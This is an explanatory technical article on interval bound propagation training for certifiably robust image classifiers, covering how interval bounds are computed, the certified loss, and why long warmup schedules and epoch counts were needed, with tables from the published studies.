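# Long warmup schedules and epoch counts in interval bound propagation training

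## Certified robustness and how interval bounds are computed

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method of training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that small changes to the input provably leave the answer unchanged. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, and these bounds hold for all permitted changes at once. If the output bounds still rank the correct class first, then none of those changes can alter the answer. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev first trained networks with interval bounds in 2018. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) then showed that the method could beat far more elaborate ones. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP has been at the core of all recent state-of-the-art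 methods for certified training.

Each IBP training step takes little compute, but the early recipes ran for up to 3,200 epochs and increased the size of the permitted input change very slowly, because faster schedules tended to fail. These failures stem from how the bounds are calculated.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An accurate image classifier can still change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Most work on IBP measures its size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. The permitted images then form a box called the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every image x′ whose values each lie within ε, the perturbation radius, of those in the original image x. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per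 image, and at ε = 8/255 each value can independently move up or down by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The classifier is robust at x if it gives the correct label to every image in the ball.

One can test this by attacking the classifier. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that input, but a failed one may have missed a perturbation that would succeed. For example, Gowal and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, running 200 PGD iterations with 10 random restarts on an image of an eight. The network classified the worst perturbation they found as an eight, but an exhaustive search then found another perturbation of the same size that it classified as a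 two.

A robustness proof has to cover the whole perturbation ball. Complete verifiers determine exactly whether the network is robust, but the problem is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and hard cases cannot be solved within reasonable computing budgets. Incomplete verifiers such as IBP compute bounds on the network's output. Sufficiently tight bounds prove robustness, but a network may be robust even when its bounds are too loose to prove it.

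Standard error is the share of unperturbed test examples that the network misclassifies. Verified error is the share of test examples for which the verifier could not prove correct classification within the radius. The true worst-case error lies between the error under an attack such as PGD and the verified error. For their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reported a standard error of 50.51%, a PGD error of 65.23% and a verified error of 67.96%, so the true worst-case error is between the last two figures. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have an error of 90% on all three measures. Ordinary training reduced the standard error to 16.66% but provided no robustness.

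### The interval rule

IBP starts from the box of permitted inputs and pushes it through the network one layer at a time. After each layer it keeps only a box, with one interval per neuron.

Take an affine layer (a fully connected or convolutional layer), which maps z to Wz + b. Write the incoming box as a centre μ and a radius r, so that each input value is μⱼ + dⱼ with |dⱼ| ≤ rⱼ. The i-th output is then

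(Wμ + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ.

The sum is largest when every dⱼ has the full size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, which makes it Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. It is smallest at the negative of that value. The new box therefore has

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For one neuron in one layer this interval is exact: some point of the incoming box reaches each end.

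The activation function ReLU, max(0, z), never decreases, so IBP applies it directly to the lower and upper bounds. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, classify ReLUs by the signs of their input bounds. An active ReLU has two positive bounds, and its interval passes through unchanged. An inactive ReLU has two negative bounds, so both its output bounds are zero. An unstable ReLU has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, so it may be on or off depending on the perturbation.

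Computing interval bounds takes two matrix multiplications per affine layer, one for the centre of the interval and one for its radius, so it requires about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

### A worked example

The intervals come out too wide because a box forgets how its neurons depend on each other. Two inputs, two hidden units and one output are enough to show it:

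h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

Let m be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so a positive m means a correct answer. The input is (5, 1) and ε is 0.5.

In the first layer, the centres are 5 + 1 = 6 and 5 − 1 = 4, and both radii are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The hidden intervals are therefore [5, 7] and [3, 5], and ReLU leaves them unchanged because both are positive. In the second layer, the centre is 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the radius is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives −0.5 ≤ m ≤ 3.5. IBP cannot certify this input because the lower bound is negative.

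Yet the input is robust. With both units active, m equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, and since x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the true range of m is 0.5 to 2.5. To reach the IBP minimum of −0.5, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 5. But h₁ = 5 requires x₁ = 4.5 and h₂ = 5 requires x₁ = 5.5, so no single input reaches that minimum.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, generalize this to networks without activation functions. For two layers, the smallest box that contains all true outputs has radius |W₂W₁|ε, whereas IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel as they do in the exact calculation. The two radii agree for every input box only if, for each input-output pair, the products of weights along all the paths between them have the same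 sign (or are zero). In the example, the two paths from x₂ both contribute +1, so x₂ causes no loss. All of the excess width comes from x₁, whose paths contribute +1 and −1. The ratio of true radius to IBP radius, which Mao and colleagues call tightness, is 1/2 here. In deeper networks, the excess compounds from layer to layer.

### The certified loss

Gowal and colleagues train with these bounds by building the loss from worst-case logits. The logits are the network's raw scores, one per class, and IBP computes an interval for each. The worst case takes the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Suppose the true class has the interval [2, 4] and the other two classes have [−1, 1.5] and [0, 2.5]. The worst-case logits are then 2, 1.5 and 2.5. IBP does not certify the example because 2.5 is greater than the true class's 2.

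The certified loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss computed on these worst-case logits. For logits z and true class t, cross-entropy is

ℓ(z, t) = ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₜ)), with the sum over all classes i other than t.

The loss rises with every difference zᵢ − zₜ. For any image in the ball, each difference is at most the upper bound for class i minus the lower bound for class t, which is the difference in the worst-case logits. The certified loss is therefore at least as large as the loss at any permitted image, including the worst one. It can be larger than the worst actual loss because the intervals may be too wide and because the worst cases for different classes may come from different images.

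An attack instead gives a lower bound on the maximum loss, since the loss at the perturbation it finds is at most the true maximum. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the maximum decreases. Reducing an upper bound far enough does guarantee that the maximum decreases.

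The full training objective mixes the certified loss with the ordinary one:

L = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss).

If the unperturbed logits in the example are 3, 0.25 and 1.25, the ordinary loss is about 0.21 and the certified loss about 1.18, so κ = 1/2 gives 0.70. The certified term bounds the worst-case loss, but the mixture is not guaranteed to when κ is above zero. At ε = 0 the intervals shrink to points, so the two terms are equal and L is the ordinary loss for any κ. Gowal and colleagues start at κ = 1 and lower it during training to 0 or 1/2, whichever gives the better result. Some later work dropped this transition, which Kaulen and colleagues consider a mistake. Their automated search found better combinations of standard and certified accuracy for IBP when the ordinary loss kept more weight.

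Bounding the difference between two logits directly, rather than bounding each logit separately, can further tighten the bounds at the last layer. This difference is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so one can subtract the two rows of weights before taking absolute values. If a neuron's interval has radius r and its weights for the two classes are 1 and 0.9, it adds 1.9r to the radius of the difference when the logits are bounded separately, but only 0.1r when the rows are subtracted first. In an ablation on a small network, this step lowered the verified error by 3.88 percentage points.

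### Why loose bounds can become tight

Training turned out not to need bounds tighter than IBP, although much tighter ones were available in 2018 and most researchers expected to need them. IBP was enough because the width of its intervals depends on the weights, which training changes. Training can therefore lower the certified loss by increasing the true margin or by reducing the slack in the bound.

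The worked example shows the second. If both weights on x₁ are reduced from 1 to 0.4, the hidden centres become 3 and 1, the hidden radii become 0.7, and both units stay active. The network still computes the same function over the permitted inputs, so the margin's centre is still 1.5 and its true range is still 0.5 to 2.5. But its IBP radius falls from 2 to 1.4, so the IBP interval is now [0.1, 2.9] and IBP certifies the input.

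Gowal and colleagues measured the size of this effect in practice by checking their IBP-trained networks twice, with IBP alone and with an exact solver. The solver had ten minutes per test image. If it ran out of time, they tried a linear-programming relaxation, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error, so the solver's error rates may be slightly too high. MNIST, in the table, is a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

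| Dataset | Radius ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the solver certified only about half a percentage point more of the test set than IBP did. According to Shi and colleagues, training for that network also used PGD adversarial examples, so this is not a pure IBP result. At 2/255 the gap is almost six points, and the adaptation is clearly less complete. This fits the measurements of Mao and colleagues on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where tightness after IBP training was 0.803 at 2/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, compared with 0.007 after training on PGD attacks at 8/255. They also proved that, for networks without activation functions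 and under some conditions on the gradients, the part of the IBP loss due to the radius pushes tightness up.

The adaptation is specific to IBP. Zhang and colleagues took an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network with a verified error of 73.34% at 8/255 and checked it with two linear relaxations, which usually give much tighter bounds than IBP. The verified error rose to 82.68% with one and 91.44% with the other.

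Tight intervals also restrict what the network can compute, because they require the signs of the weights to agree. In Mao and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, the IBP-trained network had a standard error of 57.8%, against 30.7% for the PGD-trained one.

Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional points and tracked the interval bounds around a single input. The box formed by these bounds was very loose at first and tightened around the true outputs only as training went on. With a large ε, an untrained network's certified loss mostly reflects this looseness, so training begins with a small ε.

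### Schedules and benchmarks

A step is one update of the weights, computed on one batch of training examples, and the batch size is the number of examples in that batch. An epoch is one pass over the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 steps at Shi and colleagues' batch size of 128 and about 31 at Gowal and colleagues' batch size of 1,600. The same number of epochs can therefore mean very different numbers of updates in different papers.

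An IBP schedule has three phases. In the clean phase, the network trains at ε = 0 with the ordinary loss. During the ramp, ε rises from 0 to the target radius. In the full-radius phase, the network trains at the target radius for the remaining epochs. Shi and colleagues write a schedule as a sum, so 1 + 80 + 79 means one clean epoch, 80 epochs of ramp and 79 at full radius. Warmup here means the clean phase and the ramp together, as in their paper. Gowal and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues use the word for the clean phase alone.

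Many of the comparisons use TinyImageNet as well as MNIST and CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes, and the comparisons on it usually use ε = 1/255. The usual network is CNN-7, which has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 units and a final classification layer. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had the same layer widths and about 17 million parameters.

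## The original schedule: raising the perturbation radius over thousands of epochs

Training with interval bounds predates the long schedule. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, based their approach on abstract interpretation, a technique that follows a whole set of inputs through a computation at once. The box was one of several shapes they used to enclose that set. Others, such as zonotopes, were tighter but took more computation. Gowal and colleagues kept the box but replaced the earlier softplus loss with cross-entropy, merged the last layer into the bound on the logit differences, and added what they call a curriculum, which raises ε slowly from zero.

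IBP became known for the length of its schedule, but Zhang and colleagues note that other certified training methods of 2018, including one based on linear relaxations, also raised ε gradually.

### The recipe step by step

Let t be the current step, C the number of steps in the clean phase and R the number in the ramp. Progress along the ramp is then

p = 0 in the clean phase, p = (t − C)/R during the ramp, and p = 1 afterwards.

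Both scheduled quantities depend on p alone:

ε(t) = p · (target radius) and κ(t) = 1 − p · (1 − final κ).

Both therefore change linearly over the ramp, with κ ending at 1/2 or 0. Each training step computes the mixed loss L on one batch with the current ε(t) and κ(t), then updates the weights with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the update size for each weight. The learning rate, which scales the updates, starts at 0.001 and drops tenfold at each of two fixed steps.

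On CIFAR-10, training for a test radius of 8/255 uses a target radius of 8.8/255. The clean phase lasts 5,000 steps and the ramp 50,000. With a final κ of 1/2, the schedule passes through these values:

| Step | ε | κ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.88/255 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| 30,000 | 4.4/255 | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 55,000 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
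| 90,000 | 8.8/255 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

Training ends at step 100,000. During the ramp, ε takes about 5,700 steps, or 182 epochs, to grow by one brightness level out of 255.

Training introduces the certified loss gradually, starting with small boxes and a small weight. At step 10,000, a tenth of the way up the ramp, the weight is only 0.05, so the network still trains almost entirely on unperturbed images when it first uses intervals.

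The final value of κ also matters long after the ramp. Zhang and colleagues trained the original paper's largest network with plain IBP at 8/255, changing only the κ schedule. When κ fell from 1 to 1/2, the standard error was 49.01% and the verified error 72.68%. When it fell to 0, the standard error was 58.43% and the verified error 70.81%. Dropping the ordinary loss altogether therefore lowered verified error by less than two points and raised standard error by more than nine. They also tried κ = 0 from the start, which gave a standard error of 59.41% and a verified error of 71.22%. The starting value had much less effect on the trade-off than the final one, although they warn that IBP can become unstable without the ordinary loss.

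The learning rate first drops 5,000 steps after ε reaches its target. The schedules for the other datasets, and the later ones described below, also raise ε to its target before lowering the learning rate. This order makes sense if the weights have to keep adapting while the boxes grow, since with a small learning rate during the ramp they would adapt too slowly to keep up with the radius.

### Steps and epochs on four datasets

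Gowal and colleagues specify the phases in steps, and the table shows the equivalent epochs in brackets. SVHN is a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs of digits from house numbers. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Gowal and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Batch size | Clean phase | Ramp | Full-radius phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
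| MNIST | 100 | 2,000 (3) | 10,000 (17) | 48,000 (80) | 60,000 (100) |
| SVHN | about 1,600 | 5,000 (110) | 50,000 (1,100) | 45,000 (990) | 100,000 (2,200) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,600 | 5,000 (160) | 50,000 (1,600) | 45,000 (1,440) | 100,000 (3,200) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 1,024 | 10,000 (8) | 100,000 (80) | 90,000 (72) | 200,000 (160) |

The SVHN batch size in the table is a correction. The paper gives 50, but training for 2,200 epochs on 73,257 images in 100,000 steps requires a batch size of about 1,600.

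IBP therefore did not always require thousands of epochs. Training on MNIST took 100, with a ramp of only 17. The ImageNet run had a twentieth as many epochs as the CIFAR-10 run, mostly because the dataset is larger. It had twice as many steps and processed more images in total (about 205 million against 160 million). Even so, 160 epochs may not have been enough for a good ImageNet classifier. The resulting network had a standard error of 84.04% and a verified error of 93.87% at ε = 1/255, while always predicting the same class would give an error of 99.9%.

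Much shorter runs still produced usable networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10, the two datasets with the longest schedules. With a batch size of 50, training for 240 epochs on SVHN came within 1% of the full run's verified error, and training for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 gave a verified error of 71.70% at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

On MNIST, the ramp takes up a sixth of the training steps and the full-radius phase takes up four fifths. On the other three datasets, the ramp takes up half of the steps. Both long phases could be cut to shorten the CIFAR-10 schedule, since removing the warmup alone would leave 1,440 epochs at full radius.

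### Training without the ramp

Gowal and colleagues tested which parts of the recipe mattered by removing them one at a time on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a large radius they chose to strain the method. They trained networks of three sizes, ten times for each setting, and reported the median verified error under IBP.

| Setting | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, cross-entropy loss and merged last layer | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |
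| Ramp only, with softplus loss | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| No ramp | did not train | did not train | did not train |

Together, the loss function and the merged last layer improve accuracy by about five percentage points on the small network and two on the others. But training fails without the ramp, and the best network then reached only 11.35% accuracy.

The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that labels every image "one" has an accuracy of exactly 11.35%. The best of the failed networks had probably collapsed to this kind of constant answer. Collapsing is an easy way to avoid loose bounds, because a constant network's output intervals have zero width at any perturbation radius.

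The experiment compares a ramp of 10,000 steps with no ramp, so it shows that IBP needs some gradual increase at this radius, but not that CIFAR-10 needs a ramp of 1,600 epochs. The ramp that worked for the MNIST networks lasted 17 epochs.

In IBP-trained networks, most of the first-layer filter weights are close to zero, which Gowal and colleagues take as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent. Larger networks are therefore often preferable, but the interval bounds of their intermediate layers can explode, and they give this as the main reason for scheduling ε carefully. Network size doesn't fully explain the need for a schedule, however, because without the ramp even the small network, with two convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, failed at ε = 0.4. Gowal and colleagues also suggested using tighter but slower bounds early in training,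 an idea that Zhang and colleagues developed into CROWN-IBP.

Training with the ramp was repeatable. Ten independent runs of the large network on MNIST gave similar curves of accuracy under PGD attack. The curves clearly show the effect of the rising radius between steps 2,000 and 12,000.

### A target above the test radius

The ramp usually ends beyond the radius at which the network will be tested. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Gowal and colleagues set the target 10% higher, so a network meant for 8/255 trains at 8.8/255 and one meant for 2/255 trains at 2.2/255. On MNIST they went much further. They trained networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and reported, for each test radius, the one with the lowest verified error:

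| Test radius | Best target radius | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.06% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.66% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.66% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.66% |

A single network, trained at a radius of 0.4, was the best at three of the four radii. The researchers chose it by its error on the test set, which biases its verified errors slightly downward.

The target radius in training can safely be larger than the one used for evaluation because the smaller box lies inside the larger one. If IBP certifies an image at 8.8/255, it also certifies it at 8/255. Training at the larger radius therefore requires a margin that can offset some of the difference between training and test images. It also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, as the standard errors in the table show.

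Gowal and colleagues say only that training at a higher radius generalizes better. Zhang and colleagues investigated why and found overfitting. When they trained MNIST networks with CROWN-IBP at the same small radius used for testing, many reached verified errors close to zero on the training set. One network at ε = 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. Adding a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised the training error to 0.98% and lowered the test error to 3.60%.

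Their plain IBP results fit this account. With training and test radius both at 0.1 and κ at 0, eight medium-sized networks had a median verified error of 6.25%, worse than the 5.74% of ten small ones. At 0.4 the medium networks did better, with 16.54% against 18.89%. Extra capacity seems to hurt when the box is too small to use it up. This evidence all comes from MNIST, where networks can fit the training set almost perfectly, so it supports the 10% margin on CIFAR-10 only by analogy.

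### How later recipes changed the lengths

Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the original CIFAR-10 results, so they kept the 3,200 epochs and the 1,600-epoch ramp. They doubled the clean phase to 320 epochs, halved the initial learning rate, and cut the batch size to 1,024 to fit in memory. They also moved the learning rate drops from 60% and 90% of the way through training to 81% and 95% (epochs 2,600 and 3,040).

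These changes slightly lowered the verified error under IBP, from 73.52% with the original schedule to 72.68% with Zhang and colleagues' schedule. Zhang and colleagues got the 73.52% figure from the original team. The published error of 68.44% is not a fair baseline because that network needed an extra loss on PGD examples.

In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that computes linear bounds for almost any network architecture. They cut CIFAR-10 training to 2,000 epochs and the ramp to 800, and kept the target radius 10% above the test radius. The next table gives the phases in epochs, and its last column gives the length of the ramp in steps, calculated from the batch size.

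| Recipe | Batch size | Clean phase | Ramp | Full-radius phase | Total | Steps in ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | 256 | 10 | 50 | 140 | 200 | 12,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, large network | 1,024 | 320 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 3,200 | 78,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, smaller networks | 128 | 10 | 120 | 70 | 200 | 47,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 200 | 800 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 156,000 |
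| Xu and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 120 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 800 | 333,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 110 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 | 932,000 |

In two of these rows, the phases do not sum to the stated total. The phases that Xu and colleagues list sum to 2,100 epochs for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for TinyImageNet, so at least one number in each row must be wrong. If the clean phase on CIFAR-10 were 100 epochs, the total would be 2,000, as stated, and the warmup would last 900 epochs.

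The 120-epoch ramp for the smaller CIFAR-10 networks has nearly as many updates as the original 1,600-epoch ramp because its batches are much smaller. The 800-epoch ramp has three times as many updates.

These schedules are not necessarily the best ones for IBP. Zhang and colleagues designed the schedule in the MNIST row for CROWN-IBP, and at a test radius of 0.4 it lowered that method's verified error from 12.84% to 12.06%. Plain IBP became one to two points worse under the same schedule, so they kept the original 100-epoch schedule for their IBP baseline.

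### The shape of the ramp

The original recipe raises the perturbation radius ε linearly. Every step adds the same small amount, so ε never jumps suddenly late in training, when the boxes are already large. Relative to its current value, however, ε grows fastest at the start. It doubles between the first and second steps of the ramp and grows by only one fifty-thousandth in the last step.

Xu and colleagues therefore increase ε exponentially for the first 40% of the ramp and linearly for the remaining 60%. They say they do this to avoid a sudden growth of ε at the beginning, when the weights come straight from ordinary training and the interval bounds are loosest.

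A calculation shows how much gentler this is. Take a ramp of 800 epochs to 8.8/255. Exponential growth can't start from zero, so suppose that it starts at 0.01/255, and that the curve and the straight line meet at epoch 320 with the same slope. (These two choices are only for illustration.)

| Epochs into the ramp | Linear | Exponential, then linear |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.88/255 | 0.03/255 |
| 320 | 3.52/255 | 1.09/255 |
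| 560 | 6.16/255 | 4.95/255 |
| 800 | 8.80/255 | 8.80/255 |

After 80 epochs, the split ramp's radius is less than a twentieth of the linear ramp's. To make up the difference, ε rises about 46% faster in the split ramp's straight part than on the linear ramp. The slower start therefore requires a steeper finish, and a very short ramp would make that finish steeper still.

Xu and colleagues also used gradient clipping. Whenever the gradient's length exceeded 8, they scaled it down to 8, which limits how far a batch with an unusually large certified loss can move the weights in a single update.

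## Why interval bounds make early training unstable

Shi and colleagues argue that a long warmup is needed because bounds explode from layer to layer at initialization, and training then tends to tighten them by switching neurons off.

### The difference gain

Let Δᵢ be the widths of the intervals in layer i before the ReLU (upper bound minus lower bound), and δᵢ the widths after it. The interval rule multiplies widths by absolute weights, so

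Δᵢ = |Wᵢ| δᵢ₋₁.

Each neuron in layer i has nᵢ inputs. For a convolutional layer this is the number of weights in one filter, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576. Shi and colleagues assume that the initial weights are independent random numbers from a distribution that is symmetric about zero. The weights of layer i are then also independent of the incoming widths, and the expected width is

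E(Δᵢ) = nᵢ · E|Wᵢ| · E(δᵢ₋₁).

ReLU halves the expected width. By symmetry, an interval from l to u is exactly as likely as its mirror image from −u to −l. The interval [1, 3], for example, keeps its width of 2, while [−3, −1] shrinks to zero. In general, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, so the two widths after the ReLU always add up to u − l, and their average is half the original width. Putting E(δᵢ₋₁) = ½E(Δᵢ₋₁) into the formula gives the difference gain:

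E(Δᵢ) / E(Δᵢ₋₁) = (nᵢ/2) · E|Wᵢ|.

A gain of 1 keeps the bounds stable, and larger gains compound from layer to layer.

The standard initializations have large gains because they are designed to keep the signal stable in ordinary training. A neuron adds up n random terms, which partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n. Weights of about 1/√n therefore keep the signal at a steady size. Interval widths are sums of absolute values, which can't cancel, so they grow like n. With the same weights, the intervals widen by a factor of order √n in every layer.

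The table gives the gains that Shi and colleagues measured, averaged over 100 random trials.

| Initialization | Formula | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 0.25√n | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | 0.40√n | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Kaiming, uniform | 0.61√n | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | 0.56√n | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
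| Orthogonal | none given | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |

"Xavier, uniform" here means weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their average absolute value is 1/(2√n), so the gain is √n/4. For uniform Kaiming weights, the paper gives a factor of √3/4, or 0.43, but its measured values fit √6/4, or 0.61. Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used uniform Xavier initialization, and Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialization.

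### Growth through CNN-7

The gains multiply. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 with uniform Xavier weights, the widths grow as follows up to the last hidden layer:

| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Gain | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 7.8 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 47 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 397 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.48 | 3,370 |
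| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 152,000 |

At ε = 8/255, each pixel's interval is 16/255 wide, or about 0.063. The intervals in the last hidden layer would then be about 9,600 wide. With the orthogonal initialization, the intervals would grow by a factor of about 2.5 million in total.

This idealized estimate applies only to random weights and leaves out batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer. It also halves the width one time too many, because no ReLU comes before the first layer, so the growth should be about twice the estimate.

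Interval widths also grow by a very large factor in real networks. Shi and colleagues trained a CNN-7 with batch normalization and compared the interval widths in its last layer with those of the input, reporting the ratio as a logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio was about 12 million in the first epoch and had fallen to about 150,000 by the fourth. Batch normalization can itself widen the intervals, because it scales up the values in any layer where they vary little.

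Looser initial bounds seem to hurt the final result, but only slightly if there is still a ramp. When Shi and colleagues switched plain IBP from Xavier to Kaiming weights, the verified error on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.01% to 68.07%. According to the formula, the Kaiming bounds start more than a hundred times wider than the Xavier bounds, but the network had an 80-epoch ramp to tighten them.

### What wide bounds do to the loss

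Write cᵢ for the centre of the interval for logit i and rᵢ for its radius. The worst-case difference between a wrong class i and the true class t is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − cₜ) + (rᵢ + rₜ),

and the certified loss is ln(1 + Σ exp(Dᵢ)). Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the Dᵢ, with weights

pᵢ = exp(Dᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(Dⱼ)).

Suppose there are ten classes, all the centres are near zero, and rᵢ + rₜ is 1,000 for each wrong class. The loss is then about 1,002, whereas guessing at random gives an ordinary loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The weights pᵢ sum to almost 1 for every image, including those the network already classifies correctly.

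In each Dᵢ, the centres measure how well the network separates the classes, and the radii measure how loose the bounds are. Shrinking all the weights of one layer by 1% reduces the radii by about 1%, which lowers the loss by 10, more than any realistic improvement in the centres could. The gradient therefore mostly pushes the weights towards zero, whatever the labels are. Adam and gradient clipping limit the size of an update, but they don't restore the balance between the part that comes from the centres and the part that comes from the radii. A network that shrinks far enough gives the same answer for every image, which is probably what happened in the MNIST runs without a ramp. This explanation follows from the formula, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure the two parts of the gradient separately.

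A slow ramp keeps the radii small while the weights adapt. As long as no ReLU changes state, the interval widths are proportional to ε. On the first step of the original CIFAR-10 ramp, ε is 1/50,000 of its target, so a hidden interval that would be about 10,500 wide at the target is about 0.2 wide. This estimate uses the growth in the table, although the clean phase has changed the weights by then. Each time ε doubles, training has to halve the growth through the network to keep the output intervals at the same width. If ε rises faster than the weights can adapt, the radii dominate the loss again. Shi and colleagues describe the long warmup as a slow way to find a better initialization for training at the target radius.

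In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) tracked the hidden intervals during training. In successful runs of plain IBP on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, these intervals settled even though the loss doesn't refer to them directly. The researchers then trained a small network on MNIST with a target ε of 0.4, raising ε 2.5 times faster than in the original recipe. Training no longer converged, and the hidden intervals never settled. The same fast ramp worked once they added a penalty on the widths of the hidden intervals, so wide intervals probably helped cause the failure.

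Even at the original ramp speed, training was not always stable. In one CIFAR-10 run at 4/255 with a large network, the standard error quickly fell to about 20%, but the verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. Morawiecki and colleagues report a 150-epoch ramp for CIFAR-10, so ε was probably still rising for most of that time.

### Why training switches ReLUs off

Training can also narrow the bounds by making neurons inactive. An inactive ReLU always outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the widths in the next layer. Inactive neurons are also the only ones for which IBP has no relaxation error, because for the others it keeps the range of the output but not how the output depends on the input.

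The small network from the worked example, with margin m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, illustrates the effect. Its hidden intervals are [5, 7] and [3, 5], so the interval for m is [−0.5, 3.5] and IBP can't certify the input (5, 1). Lowering the second unit's bias by 6 changes its input interval to [−3, −1], so the unit is inactive and h₂ is zero. If the constant in the output also changes from −0.5 to −4.5, the margin is h₁ − 4.5 and its interval is [0.5, 2.5]. The radius has halved, the bound is exact, and IBP certifies the input.

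But after the change, the network's output depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. At the input (3, 1), the margin falls from 1.5 to −0.5, so the network now misclassifies that input if it belongs to the same class.

Such a change is hard to undo. When a neuron is inactive for a training image, neither the ordinary loss nor the certified loss on that image sends any gradient to the neuron's incoming weights. If it is inactive for all the images, it can recover only through changes in earlier layers. Shi and colleagues argue that too many such neurons reduce what the network can represent and block gradients to earlier layers. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, also found that most neurons die during both IBP and CROWN-IBP training, and they too believe this hurts performance.

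Almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training, and most gradually become either active or inactive. Shi and colleagues found that in a CNN-7 trained without batch normalization for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 90.6% of neurons were inactive, 7.4% were active, and the remaining 2% were unstable.

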